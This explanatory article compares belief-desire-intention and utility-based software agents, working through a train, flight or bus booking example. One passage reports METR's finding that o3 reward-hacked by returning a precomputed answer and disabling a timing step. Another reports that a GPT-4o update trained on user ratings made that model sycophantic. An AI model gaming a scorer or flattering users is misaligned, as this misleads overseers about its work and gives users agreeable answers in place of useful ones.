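# Belief-desire-intention and utility-based designs for software agents

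## What are BDI agents and utility-based agents?

A software agent is a program that acts on its own in some environment to meet objectives that people set for it. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents and utility-based agents are two long-established designs. A BDI agent holds goals, commits to plans that serve them, and keeps to those plans until it has reason to stop. A utility-based agent assigns numerical values to the possible outcomes of its actions and takes the action with the highest expected value. The BDI design grew out of philosophy and robotics in the 1980s, while the utility-based design rests on older work in economics, statistics and operations research.

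Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge defines one as a computer system that sits in an environment and can act there autonomously, without the intervention of humans or other systems, to meet its design objectives. Even a thermostat meets this definition. Wooldridge reserves the term "intelligent agent" for a system that also responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative in pursuing its goals, and can interact with other agents or people. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term is hardly needed for a thermostat, but it is useful for a program that books travel or spends money, because somebody else bears the consequences of the program's choices.

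Suppose an assistant program must get its user to a 14:00 meeting in another city. It can book a train, a flight or a bus.

| Option | Fare | Probability of arriving on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train | £60 | 0.95 |
| Flight | £120 | 0.99 |
| Bus | £20 | 0.70 |

Arriving on time is worth £200 to the principal, and arriving late is worth nothing. More expensive tickets give a better chance of arriving on time, so no option is best on both price and punctuality.

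### What the terms mean

In a program, mental terms such as "belief" and "desire" label ordinary data. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, points out that a belief may be the value of a variable, a relational database or a formula in logic.

A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true of the world. It may be false, as when the assistant still believes the train is running after the operator has cancelled it. A *desire* is a state of affairs the agent would like to bring about. Desires may conflict. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* gives the example of an air traffic system that has to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also maximizing use of the runway, and may be unable to do all three. The travel assistant has a milder conflict, since it would like its principal both to arrive on time and to spend little.

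A *goal* is a desire the agent is set to pursue, stated as a condition that is either met or not met, such as "the principal is in the meeting room by 14:00". Much of the literature uses "desire" and "goal" interchangeably. An *intention* is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to and that now guides its actions. Once the assistant intends to send its principal by train, it stops comparing fares and starts working out how to get the principal to the station.

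BDI programs mostly draw their plans from a *plan library*, a store of recipes that a programmer has written in advance. Each recipe has a trigger, a condition of use and a list of steps, as de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan describe in *BDI Agent Architectures*. For example, a new meeting in another city might trigger a recipe that applies only if a railway connects the two places. Its steps would be to check the timetable, buy a ticket and send it to the principal. The program runs in a cycle that updates beliefs, selects recipes and carries out the next step of an intention. It uses two kinds of reasoning. *Deliberation* is deciding which goals to pursue, such as whether the principal should attend in person or join by video. *Means-end reasoning* is working out how to achieve a chosen goal, such as whether to travel by train, flight or bus. *Reconsideration* is stopping to deliberate again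 about existing intentions, as the assistant might after learning of a rail strike. A *commitment strategy* is the rule for when the agent may drop an intention.

A utility-based agent needs a different set of terms. Its beliefs are probabilities. Where a typical BDI program either holds that the train will be on time or does not, the utility-based assistant holds it to degree 0.95. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, so that the agent can weigh outcomes against one another; for the trip it could be the value of the arrival to the principal less the fare. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

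EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum is over its possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* given the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. For the bus, the sum has two terms, one for arriving on time and one for arriving late.

The trip as stated calls for a single choice. For a sequence of choices, designers often use a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state of the trip could record where the principal is, what time it is and which tickets they hold. The transition probabilities would give the chance of each next state for each action, and the rewards would count fares as losses and a punctual arrival as a gain. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters. In a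 *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent can observe only part of the state. For example, the assistant can read the departure board but cannot see whether the line ahead is clear. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The assistant's policy might send the principal to the airport if the train is cancelled early enough in the morning. Designers can compute the best policy using the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it.

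### Bratman's theory of intention

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) proposes to explain intention by starting with people's intentions about the future. When Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, began to write about intention in the early 1980s, a number of philosophers thought an intention was nothing more than certain desires and beliefs. On their account, someone who raises an arm intending to signal for a cab wants to signal for a cab and believes that raising an arm will do it, and the desire and belief stand in the right relation, perhaps a causal one, to the movement. This is a natural way to explain what people are doing now, but Bratman thought it a poor guide to what they plan to do later. People sometimes settle in advance on one of several options that their desires and beliefs leave equally attractive, and then arrange other things around that choice.

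Bratman also argued that rationality requires more of intentions than of ordinary desires. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that they cannot do both, but intending both with the same knowledge is a mistake. Intentions should fit together into one plan that could succeed in a world where the agent's beliefs are true, a requirement Bratman calls strong consistency. He acknowledged that his case against the reduction was indirect. He sketched a theory of intention that does without it and argued from the plausibility of the sketch, which leaves some room to treat intentions as unusually disciplined desires.

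Most accounts of BDI agents start from Bratman's (1987) book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which develops a planning theory of intention. Bratman gave two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of making each decision when it arises, and later summarised them in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to do some of it beforehand. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, which is hard when nothing about the future is settled.

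In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so the relevant options are ways to get from the hotel to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Prior intentions thus limit the options, and the agent compares the pros and cons of only those that remain.

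For this to work, intentions have to resist reconsideration to some degree. The philosopher Donald Davidson had likened a present intention about the future to an "interim report", a judgement of what is best given one's current beliefs, which one has no general reason to act on if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman replied that this comparison overlooks how much work it takes to reopen a decision. By then, people have usually made other plans that depend on the original one, and a traveller who changes course has to rework those too. Even so, he assumed that practical rationality is at bottom a matter of satisfying rational desires, and that plans have authority only because they help do this over the long run. A decision theorist could accept much of this, so the two traditions are closer here than the contrast between "commitment" and "calculation" suggests.

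### Agents with limited time to think

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a specification for a machine. They observed that AI researchers had studied planning, the search for a sequence of actions that achieves a given goal, while decision theorists had studied how to choose among given alternatives. An agent has to do both while the world around it changes. They allowed that choosing the course of action with the highest expected utility might be a plausible model for an idealised agent that could calculate it instantly. A real agent needs time for the calculation, and the longer it takes, the more likely events are to invalidate its starting assumptions. Most AI planners of the day had a similar weakness, because their designs relied on the world not changing until the plan was ready.

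The proposed remedy was to let the agent's existing plans limit how much thinking remains. The agent starts with partial plans. A means-end reasoner suggests ways to fill the gaps in them, and an opportunity analyser suggests further options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter then discards options that clash with what the agent already intends, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. In the travel example, an assistant that has settled on the train would normally discard an offer of a cheap bus seat for the same morning without comparing the two. The filter has to need much less computation than the deliberation it saves, so Bratman and colleagues were willing to consider imperfect filters, either "leaky" (they let some incompatible options through) or "clogged" (they block some compatible ones).

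A filter this strict would make the agent dangerously stubborn, so a second mechanism, the filter override, runs alongside it. The override lists the kinds of problem and opportunity that justify reopening a plan. Bratman and colleagues work through its effects with an imaginary repair robot, Rosie, on its way to replace the picture tube in a faulty display:

- Rosie finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down. It reconsiders, turns the contrast up and saves the price of a tube.
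- Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. It weighs repair against replacement at some length and decides on repair, which is slightly better, but the gain does not cover the time spent deciding.
- Rosie deliberates in the same way about a tube so old that replacing it was the right plan all along, and the deliberation achieves nothing.
- Rosie finds a spare tube of another kind on site and ignores it. Whether that was wise depends on how much better the spare is and on what else Rosie would have had to put off in order to compare them.

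No override can get all such cases right. Tuning it to prevent wasted deliberation makes the robot miss more changes that were worth making, and vice versa. Bratman and colleagues offered a specification and a list of procedures that somebody still had to design. Their scenarios are thought experiments, so they don't show how often each kind of case arises in practice.

### From theory to program

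A similar working system already existed. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, at the research institute SRI International in California, belonged to the same Rational Agency Project at Stanford as Bratman, Israel and Pollack. Their paper *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987) describes a control system for a mobile robot, which became known as the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). It represents beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so the program can reason about them as it runs and change them as the situation requires. The robot starts to act when its plans are only partly worked out. Georgeff and Lansky tested the system on Flakey, an SRI robot, in a space station scenario that combined navigation with emergency tasks. According to *Planning Agents*, PRS was the first BDI architecture to be implemented. Engineers later used systems in this family to diagnose faults on the space shuttle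 and control factory processes.

Georgeff's argument for the BDI design, in a panel discussion published with colleagues, relies very little on philosophy. A conventional subroutine has no record of why it is running, so if it fails, the program cannot recover unless a programmer foresaw that failure. A traveller who misses a train can recover because they know where they are and remember where they want to be. Georgeff argues that a program should store beliefs and goals so that it can recover in the same way. He argues for storing intentions as well because the world may change after the system has chosen a course of action. Under decision theory it should then choose again, while a conventional program continues to the end regardless. Rao and Georgeff wanted something between the two, and a program needs a record of its chosen course to either keep to it or knowingly abandon it.

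By the 1990s, "BDI" referred to Bratman's philosophical theory, a family of logics and a kind of program, which were more loosely connected than the shared name suggests. The logics are formal languages for stating what an agent believes, desires and intends, and how these constrain one another. For example, one possible axiom lets an agent desire only what it believes to be an option, while a weaker one only forbids it to desire what it believes it can never have. Rao and Georgeff distinguished twelve such systems and declined to pick a correct one because they thought different agents call for different models. They also acknowledged system builders' complaint that logics nobody can compute efficiently have little bearing on practice.

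The programs are PRS and its descendants. Martha Pollack, on the same panel as Georgeff, warned against conflating these things. A designer can reject Bratman's claim that intentions should focus deliberation and still find it useful to describe a program in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Using PRS doesn't require accepting the claim either, because the programmer decides how intentions affect the rest of the reasoning. So we can't tell from the BDI label alone how firmly a program sticks to its plans. The comparison with utility-based agents is mainly about the programs, and uses the theory and the logics where they explain why the programs work as they do.

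### Where the utility-based design came from

Utility theory in its modern form began as a theory of preference. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's ranking of gambles with known probabilities meets a few conditions, the person ranks them as if by calculating their expected utilities. The usual modern statement has four conditions. First, the person can compare any two gambles. Second, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. Third, in that case, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Fourth, a preference between two gambles does not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. The ranking then determines the utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

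In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that probabilities are given in advance. He started from a person's preferences among acts whose results depend on how the world turns out, and derived both the person's utilities and probabilities from those preferences. On this approach, the assistant's 0.95 for the train can be a degree of confidence, reflected in the bets it would take, rather than a frequency in the operator's records.

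Both theorems show that a person whose preferences are orderly enough chooses *as if* they were maximising expected utility, even if they never calculate it. The builder of a utility-based agent works in the other direction, writing down the probabilities and utilities and having the program compute the choice from them. The builder therefore needs a way to obtain these numbers, which the theorems do not require.

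The extension to long sequences of choices came from operations research. Richard Bellman set out the Markov decision process in 1957, and Ronald Howard published a practical method for computing policies in 1960. AI researchers later adopted this framework for planning under uncertainty and for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from the rewards it receives.

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) made the term "utility-based agent" common. It ties rationality to expected success given what the agent has perceived. A pedestrian who is hit by a door falling from an aircraft while crossing a street is unlucky, but the decision to cross was not irrational. The textbook also distinguishes goal-based agents from utility-based ones. A goal divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that do not, while a utility function grades them, which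 helps when goals conflict or when the agent cannot be certain of achieving any of them. BDI agents are roughly goal-based, though a goal-based agent in the textbook's sense need not commit itself to a plan. In the travel example, the train, the flight and the bus all meet the goal of being in the room by 14:00 if they run on time, and the goal alone gives the assistant no reason to spend £120 when £20 might be enough.

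## How does each design represent what the principal wants, and what can each leave out?

A goal in a belief-desire-intention design does not rank the outcomes that meet it, so the designer has to express anything else the principal cares about through further goals, conditions or recipes. A utility function can score a trip on its fare as well as its punctuality, but only if the designer included the fare.

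### Kinds of goal

De Silva and colleagues describe several kinds of goal in BDI programming languages. An *achievement goal* aims at something that is not yet the case. In its declarative form, it describes a state, such as "the principal is in the meeting room", and the agent drops the goal once it believes that state holds. If a colleague drives the principal there, the assistant stops looking for tickets. In its procedural form, an achievement goal is an instruction to do something, such as "book transport". In general, no change in the agent's beliefs will make it drop this kind of goal, so the assistant might buy a ticket that is no longer needed. PRS, Jason and Jadex use the procedural form, though programmers can imitate declarative goals in Jason with suitably written recipes. GOAL and 2APL use the declarative form.

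A *maintenance goal* is a condition to keep true. The assistant might have the goal that its principal always holds a valid ticket for a train due to arrive before 14:00. While the condition holds, the agent does nothing. If the operator cancels the train, the condition becomes false and the agent immediately adopts a plan to restore it. Some programming languages also accept a guard condition that triggers action before the maintained condition becomes false, so that a robot heads for its charger when its battery falls below 20% instead of waiting until it is flat.

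Achievement and maintenance goals are both special cases of goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. An achievement goal has the form "at some future time, φ", and a maintenance goal has the form "at all times, φ". Temporal logic can also express "ψ until φ", as in keeping a hotel room reserved until the principal checks in. Most BDI languages support only the simpler cases.

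Several languages, including PRS and Jadex, let the programmer give an achievement goal a failure condition, which specifies when the agent should give up the goal. This condition could be a price limit, but it would still be either met or not met, so a limit of £100 would make the agent abandon the trip over a fare of £101 and give it no reason to prefer £20 to £99.

### Conflicts between wishes

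Rao and Georgeff allow desires to conflict when they describe agents informally, but the axioms of their logic require desires, like intentions, to be consistent. A designer who follows the logic therefore has to resolve or weaken conflicting wishes before writing them down as desires. The programming languages allow an agent to hold two goals that it cannot achieve together, although a single declarative goal cannot contradict itself.

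Consistency matters most for intentions, because the agent acts on them. An assistant that intends to put its principal on the 10:00 train and on a video call from the office at 10:30 will fail at one or the other, probably after paying for the ticket. Programs can easily end up with conflicting intentions, because new events bring new intentions and many interpreters add them without working out how they interact with existing ones.

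### Reducing numbers to yes or no

Rao and Georgeff showed how to convert a decision tree with probabilities and payoffs into a model of beliefs, desires and intentions. They then reduced every probability and payoff to 0 or 1, so the agent either believes a proposition or does not, and either desires it or does not. They wanted a logic for the many cases in which designers have no good estimates of the probabilities and payoffs.

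The travel example includes estimates, so it shows what the reduction discards. Suppose the assistant believes whatever is more likely than not. It then believes that the train (0.95), the flight (0.99) and the bus (0.70) will all be on time, and it cannot tell them apart on punctuality. If it believes only what is at least 90% likely, the bus drops out and the train and the flight are tied. The assistant cannot assess under either rule whether four more percentage points of reliability are worth another £60, because it no longer has either quantity.

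The trade-off still has to be made, but the programmers make it earlier, when they write the plans. Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system, OASIS, had an agent for each arriving aircraft, and an aircraft can often meet its landing time in several ways, such as flying low at full speed. The programmers wrote plans only for the trajectories that used the least fuel, so the aircraft agents saved fuel without representing fuel economy as something anyone wanted. This works while the programmers' judgement fits the situation, but an agent built this way can't detect when it stops fitting, for example when a route that uses slightly more fuel would avoid a delay for ten other aircraft.

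The logic can also leave out costs. Rao and Georgeff discuss the principle that an agent need not intend everything it believes will follow from its intentions. This is sensible, since a person who intends to have a tooth out does not intend the pain. But it means an assistant can intend to buy a ticket, believe it costs £500, and have no attitude towards spending £500. The expense is a foreseen side effect, which counts against the plan only if some other goal or condition makes it count.

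### What a utility function contains

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, or axioms, have a compact formal statement. Write A ≽ B for "the principal considers A at least as good as B", A ≻ B for strict preference and A ~ B for indifference, where A, B and C are gambles over outcomes (a certain outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1). Then:

1. *Completeness.* For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
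2. *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
4. *Independence.* For any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the client will send a car and refund whatever ticket the assistant has bought. The outcome would then be the same for a train or a bus ticket, so this chance should not affect which ticket is better to buy.

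If the principal's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function U such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. Any other function that works has the form aU + b, with a greater than 0, so only the scale and zero point can vary. The travel example gives 200 to a punctual arrival and 0 to a late one, before subtracting the fare. On those numbers the train scores 130, the bus 120 and the flight 78. If the designer instead gives 0 to a punctual arrival and −200 to a late one, every score falls by 200, to −70, −80 and −122, and the ranking stays the same. Calling one option "twice as good" as another is therefore meaningless, but the sizes of the gaps between options matter because they determine which risks are worth taking.

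In the example, subtracting fares pound for pound means that the last £100 in the principal's account matters no more than the first, and that price matters equally whether or not the principal arrives on time. A designer may find these assumptions reasonable for a £60 ticket, but they do not follow from the theorem's axioms.

For a sequence of choices, designers usually write a reward function, which gives a number to each step, and have the agent maximise the expected value of the total:

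G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This lets the designer weigh a loss at one time against a gain at another.

A discount below 1 keeps the total finite over an endless future, but it also treats later rewards as worth less to the principal. Suppose the assistant buys the ticket at 9:00, the meeting reward comes five hours later, and γ is 0.9 per hour. The £200 then counts as 200 × 0.9⁵, or about £118. The train's score falls to about 52 and the bus's to about 63, so the assistant books the bus even though the principal's preferences haven't changed. Few people would look for the cause in γ.

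### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the axiom that real principals most obviously break. A person comparing a safer arrival with a cheaper one may be unable to say which is better, which is different from finding them equally good. If the train comes with a £5 coffee voucher, someone who was exactly indifferent between the train and the bus should now prefer the train, but someone who could not rank them will probably still be unable to.

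If a principal's preferences are incomplete, meaning that some pairs of options are unranked, no single utility function can represent them exactly. Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) shows that, under suitable versions of the other axioms, some function still gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the principal prefers A to B. But the function also gives different values to the two options in many unranked pairs, so an agent that maximises it will act on preferences that its principal doesn't have.

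One alternative is to keep a set of utility functions and rank one option above another only when every function in the set gives it higher utility. Suppose the principal can say only that punctuality is worth between £100 and £300. The train then beats the flight by £48 to £56, so the assistant can discard the flight. The train is anywhere from £15 worse to £35 better than the bus, so the assistant cannot rank those two. It needs a further rule, such as asking the principal or picking either one.

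When an assistant ranks neither of two options above the other, picking either is safe for a single choice but can lead to a loss over several. An assistant holding a train ticket and a £5 voucher might swap both for a bus ticket, then swap the bus ticket for the same train ticket without the voucher, since it ranks neither side of either swap above the other. It would then be £5 worse off on every valuation in the range. An assistant that remembered its first choice and stuck to it would have avoided the loss. This is close to Bratman's point that people settle on one of several options when their desires don't favour any one of them.

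### How each specification goes wrong

The typical error with a goal is to leave out a limit. Suppose the cheap train tickets have sold out and only a £500 ticket remains. Nothing stops an assistant from buying it if its only goal is "be at the meeting by 14:00" and its recipe for the train applies. If punctuality is worth £200, the expected utility of buying the ticket is 0.95 × 200 − 500 = −310, while missing the meeting and spending nothing would score 0. The principal would have mentioned a price limit if asked, but the goal doesn't include one unless somebody adds it.

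A utility-based assistant with the numbers above would not make this mistake. It depends instead on the value given to punctuality. Call that value V. The train and the bus are equally good when

0.95V − 60 = 0.70V − 20,

which gives 0.25V = 40 and V = £160. Below £160 the assistant books the bus. Above it the assistant books the train, until V reaches £1,500 and the flight becomes worth its price. At £200 the train leads the bus by only £10, so a designer who overestimates V by a quarter or more may send the principal on the wrong service. The damage from such an error is usually small when the options are nearly tied, because the second-best option is then nearly as good as the best.

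Leaving something out of the utility function altogether is more serious. The architecture that Lloyd and Sears propose in *An Architecture for Rational Agents* shows how this can happen. Assigning a utility to every state separately is hard when there are many states, so the designer picks a few "result variables", features of the outcome that determine its value, and assigns a utility to each combination of their values. The agent keeps a table of how likely each combination is, given its observations and action, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. States that agree on all the result variables receive the same utility, however much they differ otherwise. Lloyd and Sears describe the designer's task as finding variables for which the principal also values such states equally, or nearly equally.

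If the travel assistant's result variables are the fare and punctual arrival, a 4 a.m. train is as good as a 9 a.m. train with the same fare and chance of arriving on time. The early train may even score higher. Suppose it costs £50 and has a 0.98 chance of arriving on time. Its score is 0.98 × 200 − 50 = 146, against 130 for the ordinary train, so the assistant chooses it for a gain of £16, even though the principal has to get up in the middle of the night.

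A goal-based assistant also ignores the departure time, but it takes an acceptable recipe from its library, and the programmer may have written recipes only for sensible hours. The utility-based assistant compares every option it can find and gives up any amount of the principal's sleep for the smallest improvement in the things it counts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this effect in a model where the principal cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources and the agent's objective covers only some of them. The paper derives conditions under which continued optimisation of the incomplete objective makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low, because the agent keeps taking resources from the attributes it does not count.

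Tests of recent AI systems have produced clear cases of misspecified objectives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step that the timing depended on. The score was meant to reflect the program's speed, but o3 raised it without writing a faster program. METR found such attempts in about 30% of o3's 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of more than 1,000 runs on another. It suggested that the difference might be partly because models could see the scoring code in the first set.

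These results support the general worry about optimising an incomplete measure. They are weaker evidence about the utility-based design, because o3 is a language model whose behaviour comes from training rather than from looking up outcomes in a table of utilities. METR did not test BDI agents on the same tasks, so the percentages can't show which design goes wrong more often.

### Adding preferences to goals and plans

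BDI researchers have tried to represent some of what yes-or-no goals leave out. Some languages attach numbers to goals. De Silva and colleagues describe AgentSpeak(XL), which gives goals utilities and deadlines, and AgentSpeak(RT), which gives them priorities and deadlines. If an AgentSpeak(RT) agent cannot achieve everything in time, it pursues a set of achievable goals with the highest priority. This helps an assistant decide whether to deal with the trip or the expenses claim first, but not whether to choose a train or a bus, since both serve the same goal.

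An agent needs preferences to choose among plans, and ordinary BDI programs often leave these implicit. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers observe in *Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents* that the programmer hard-codes the priority between plans but keeps the reasons for it in their head. Padgham and Singh (2013) show in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* how this distorts the recipes. Suppose flying is generally better, but the train is better for journeys under 500 km. Programmers often get this behaviour by adding "the distance is over 500 km" to the flight recipe's condition of use. If the train for a 400 km journey is then full, the agent cannot fall back on a flight, because the recipe rules out flying instead of ranking it below the train.

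Padgham and Singh's remedy is to give each recipe a value that depends on the situation, without changing its condition of use. In their example, flying has a default value of 5, which becomes 7 for an airline rated above four stars, 2 for one rated below two stars, and −10 during a volcanic ash warning. The train has a default of 3, which rises to 8 for journeys under 500 km. The agent selects the recipe with the highest value and keeps the others in reserve.

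When several conditions hold at once, the programmer has to choose how to combine their values. Padgham and Singh offer a sum and a maximum, both of which ignore a general condition when a more specific one also applies. For a long journey on a five-star airline during an ash warning, the sum is 7 − 10 = −3, so the agent takes the train, but the maximum is 7, so the agent flies. A programmer would presumably notice this case, but it shows that sensible-looking numbers can produce an absurd choice.

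These values also have a narrower meaning than utilities. They come from the programmer's sense of which plan is better, without separate probabilities for the outcomes, so nobody can check a value of 7 against how often flights are late. Padgham and Singh also point out that their notation can express "the higher the rating, the better" only in steps, and that it cannot make the choice of airline depend on whether enough money will remain for the hotel.

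The developer supplies the numbers in Padgham and Singh's design, whereas *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems* (Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2015) lets the user supply the preferences, so one travel program can serve both a student and a business traveller. Programmers annotate the lowest-level plans with their properties (such as a five-star hotel or payment by credit card) and the resources they use. The system passes this information up the tree of goals and plans, so the agent can tell at the top which kinds of hotel each option can lead to. The user then states preferences such as "I prefer to travel by plane rather than by train" or "I prefer to spend at most $100 on transport".

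To choose between plans, the agent gives each one a penalty from 0 to 100 for every preference, adds the penalties, and tries the plans in order from the lowest total. Visser and colleagues tested this on holiday bookings, sometimes forcing a plan to fail. In one case the user preferred a backpack to other luggage, the cheapest item, and a capacity of 50 litres. A 30-litre backpack costing 80 and a 50-litre one costing 180 tied on 100 points, since each missed one preference. After the plans to buy each of the three backpacks failed, the agent bought a 40-litre bag costing 150 rather than a 50-litre suitcase costing 300. These tests show that the method does what its designers intended, but they do not measure whether users were happier with their holidays.

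This system distinguishes between goals and preferences. A user whose goal is to fly with a certain airline refuses to travel any other way, while a user who only prefers that airline will accept another. Preferences suit most wishes about travel, but they suit a spending limit badly. A preference for spending at most £100 adds a penalty of 100 points to the £500 train, and it would add the same penalty to a £101 train. If the train is the only plan left, the agent still buys the ticket, because preferences only change the order in which it tries its plans. To stop the purchase, somebody has to make the limit a condition of use or give the agent a way to compare the trip with not going.

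Visser and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not check whether a user's preferences contradict each other, and that satisfying an early preference for an expensive hotel may leave too little money to satisfy later preferences. They also wonder whether the preferences people state are their real ones. A student and a rich executive might both like the most luxurious hotel, but the student asks for a hostel only because of the budget. If that budget changed, the stored preference would be out of date.

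### Preferences without exact numbers

Another approach, *qualitative decision theory*, keeps the structure of classical decision theory but replaces its numerical probabilities and utilities with coarser rankings, such as "normally the train is on time" and "arriving on time is better than arriving late". Dastani, Hulstijn and Torre compare it with classical decision theory and BDI models in *How to decide what to do?*, and find that all three represent information and motivation in some form. Work on qualitative decision theory has concentrated on how to get from desires to candidate goals, a step that BDI programs often leave to the programmer.

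One common version ranks possible situations twice, by how normal they are and by how good they are. The agent considers only the most normal situations and adopts as goals whatever is true in the best of them. In the travel example, if the designer treats the bus as normally on time, all three services arrive punctually in every situation the agent considers, and it chooses the bus because it is cheapest. The 30% chance of the bus being late has no effect. If the designer decides that 70% is not enough for "normally", the bus is normally late and the agent chooses the train. The method therefore needs fewer numbers, but the designer must still judge how likely something has to be to count as normal.

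Qualitative theories can have results like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In *Wat is a Joint Goal?* (2002), Dastani and van der Torre build a decision and game theory from rules about beliefs and desires, and show that a group of agents that follows this theory acts as if it were maximising the joint goals it achieves.

A design can also represent what the principal wants as conditional rankings. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) adds an extended form of CP-nets to a BDI language. A CP-net records preferences that hold "other things being equal", such as a preference for the train over the flight, or for a window seat if travelling by train. The agent reasons about these preferences with the same inference engine it uses for its beliefs. CP-nets suit principals with incomplete preferences, because they can leave two options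 unranked when the principal has given no reason to prefer either. However, they cannot represent how much lateness the principal would accept to save £40.

### Learning the numbers from the principal

The designer of a utility-based agent can get the utilities from the principal instead of guessing them. The continuity axiom suggests one way. The designer gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For an outcome in between, the designer asks the principal what probability of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, would be exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain. That probability is the outcome's utility. Most people find such questions strange, and their answers can vary with the wording.

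An agent can also learn from the principal's choices. If the principal books the train from the original three options, the assistant can infer that V, the value of punctuality, lies between £160 and £1,500. A well-chosen question narrows this wide range. If the train fare were £100, a principal with V at £320 would be indifferent between the train and the bus, so asking whether the principal would still take the train shows whether V is above or below £320. Keeping a range, rather than settling on one number too soon, gives the assistant a reason to consult the principal before acting.

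Inferring what a principal wants from their choices requires assumptions about why they made them. A principal who always flies may value punctuality at over £1,500, or may have an employer who pays the fare. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell describe the general problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which is about recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that gives zero to everything, so the learner needs another criterion for choosing among them.

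Comparisons are often easier for people than numbers. Paul Christiano and colleagues used them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which had people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. The program fitted a reward function R on the assumption that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

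where R(A) is the total reward over clip A. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. The agent then learned a policy that earned a high reward under the fitted function. This makes it possible to train an agent on tasks, such as a simulated backflip, for which nobody knows how to write the reward by hand.

A function learned from people's judgements still leaves out whatever those judgements leave out. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had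 kept flattery in check. Users sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a more useful one, so training on their ratings can reward flattery.

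## How does each design choose its next action?

A BDI agent looks up a stored plan that suits the situation and carries out its next step, which is fast because programmers have done most of the reasoning in advance. A utility-based agent calculates expected values, which takes longer but lets it weigh combinations of circumstances that no programmer considered, if its model covers them.

### The BDI interpreter loop

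Rao and Georgeff described the BDI program as a loop that works on four data structures: beliefs, desires, intentions and a queue of events. Some events come from outside, such as an invitation to a meeting in Manchester. Others come from the agent's own activity, as when a plan reaches a step that calls for a further goal. Each pass through the loop has six stages:

1. *Generate options.* The program reads the event queue and lists possible responses, such as going to Manchester by train or by air.
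2. *Deliberate.* It selects which of these options to adopt.
3. *Update intentions.* It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. *Execute.* If an intention calls for an action that the agent can perform now, such as reserving a seat, the agent performs it.
5. *Take in new events.* Anything that has happened outside during the pass, such as a cancellation, joins the queue.
6. *Drop what is achieved or impossible.* The program deletes desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

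A cancellation that arrives during deliberation has no effect until the next pass, so each pass has to be quick compared with the pace of events. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that their loop, as written, was an idealisation. It assumes that the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no program can work out in general.

They made the loop practical with three simplifications taken from PRS and its successor dMARS. The program stores only plain facts about the present, such as "the 10:00 train is running", and no "either/or" or "if/then" statements. It takes its options from a plan library instead of deriving them by logical proof. It also keeps each intention as a stack of partly completed plans, with the one it is working on at the top.

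The loop does not specify how the agent deliberates. A designer could have the agent calculate expected utilities at that stage, but most BDI programs use a much simpler rule.

### Plans in AgentSpeak

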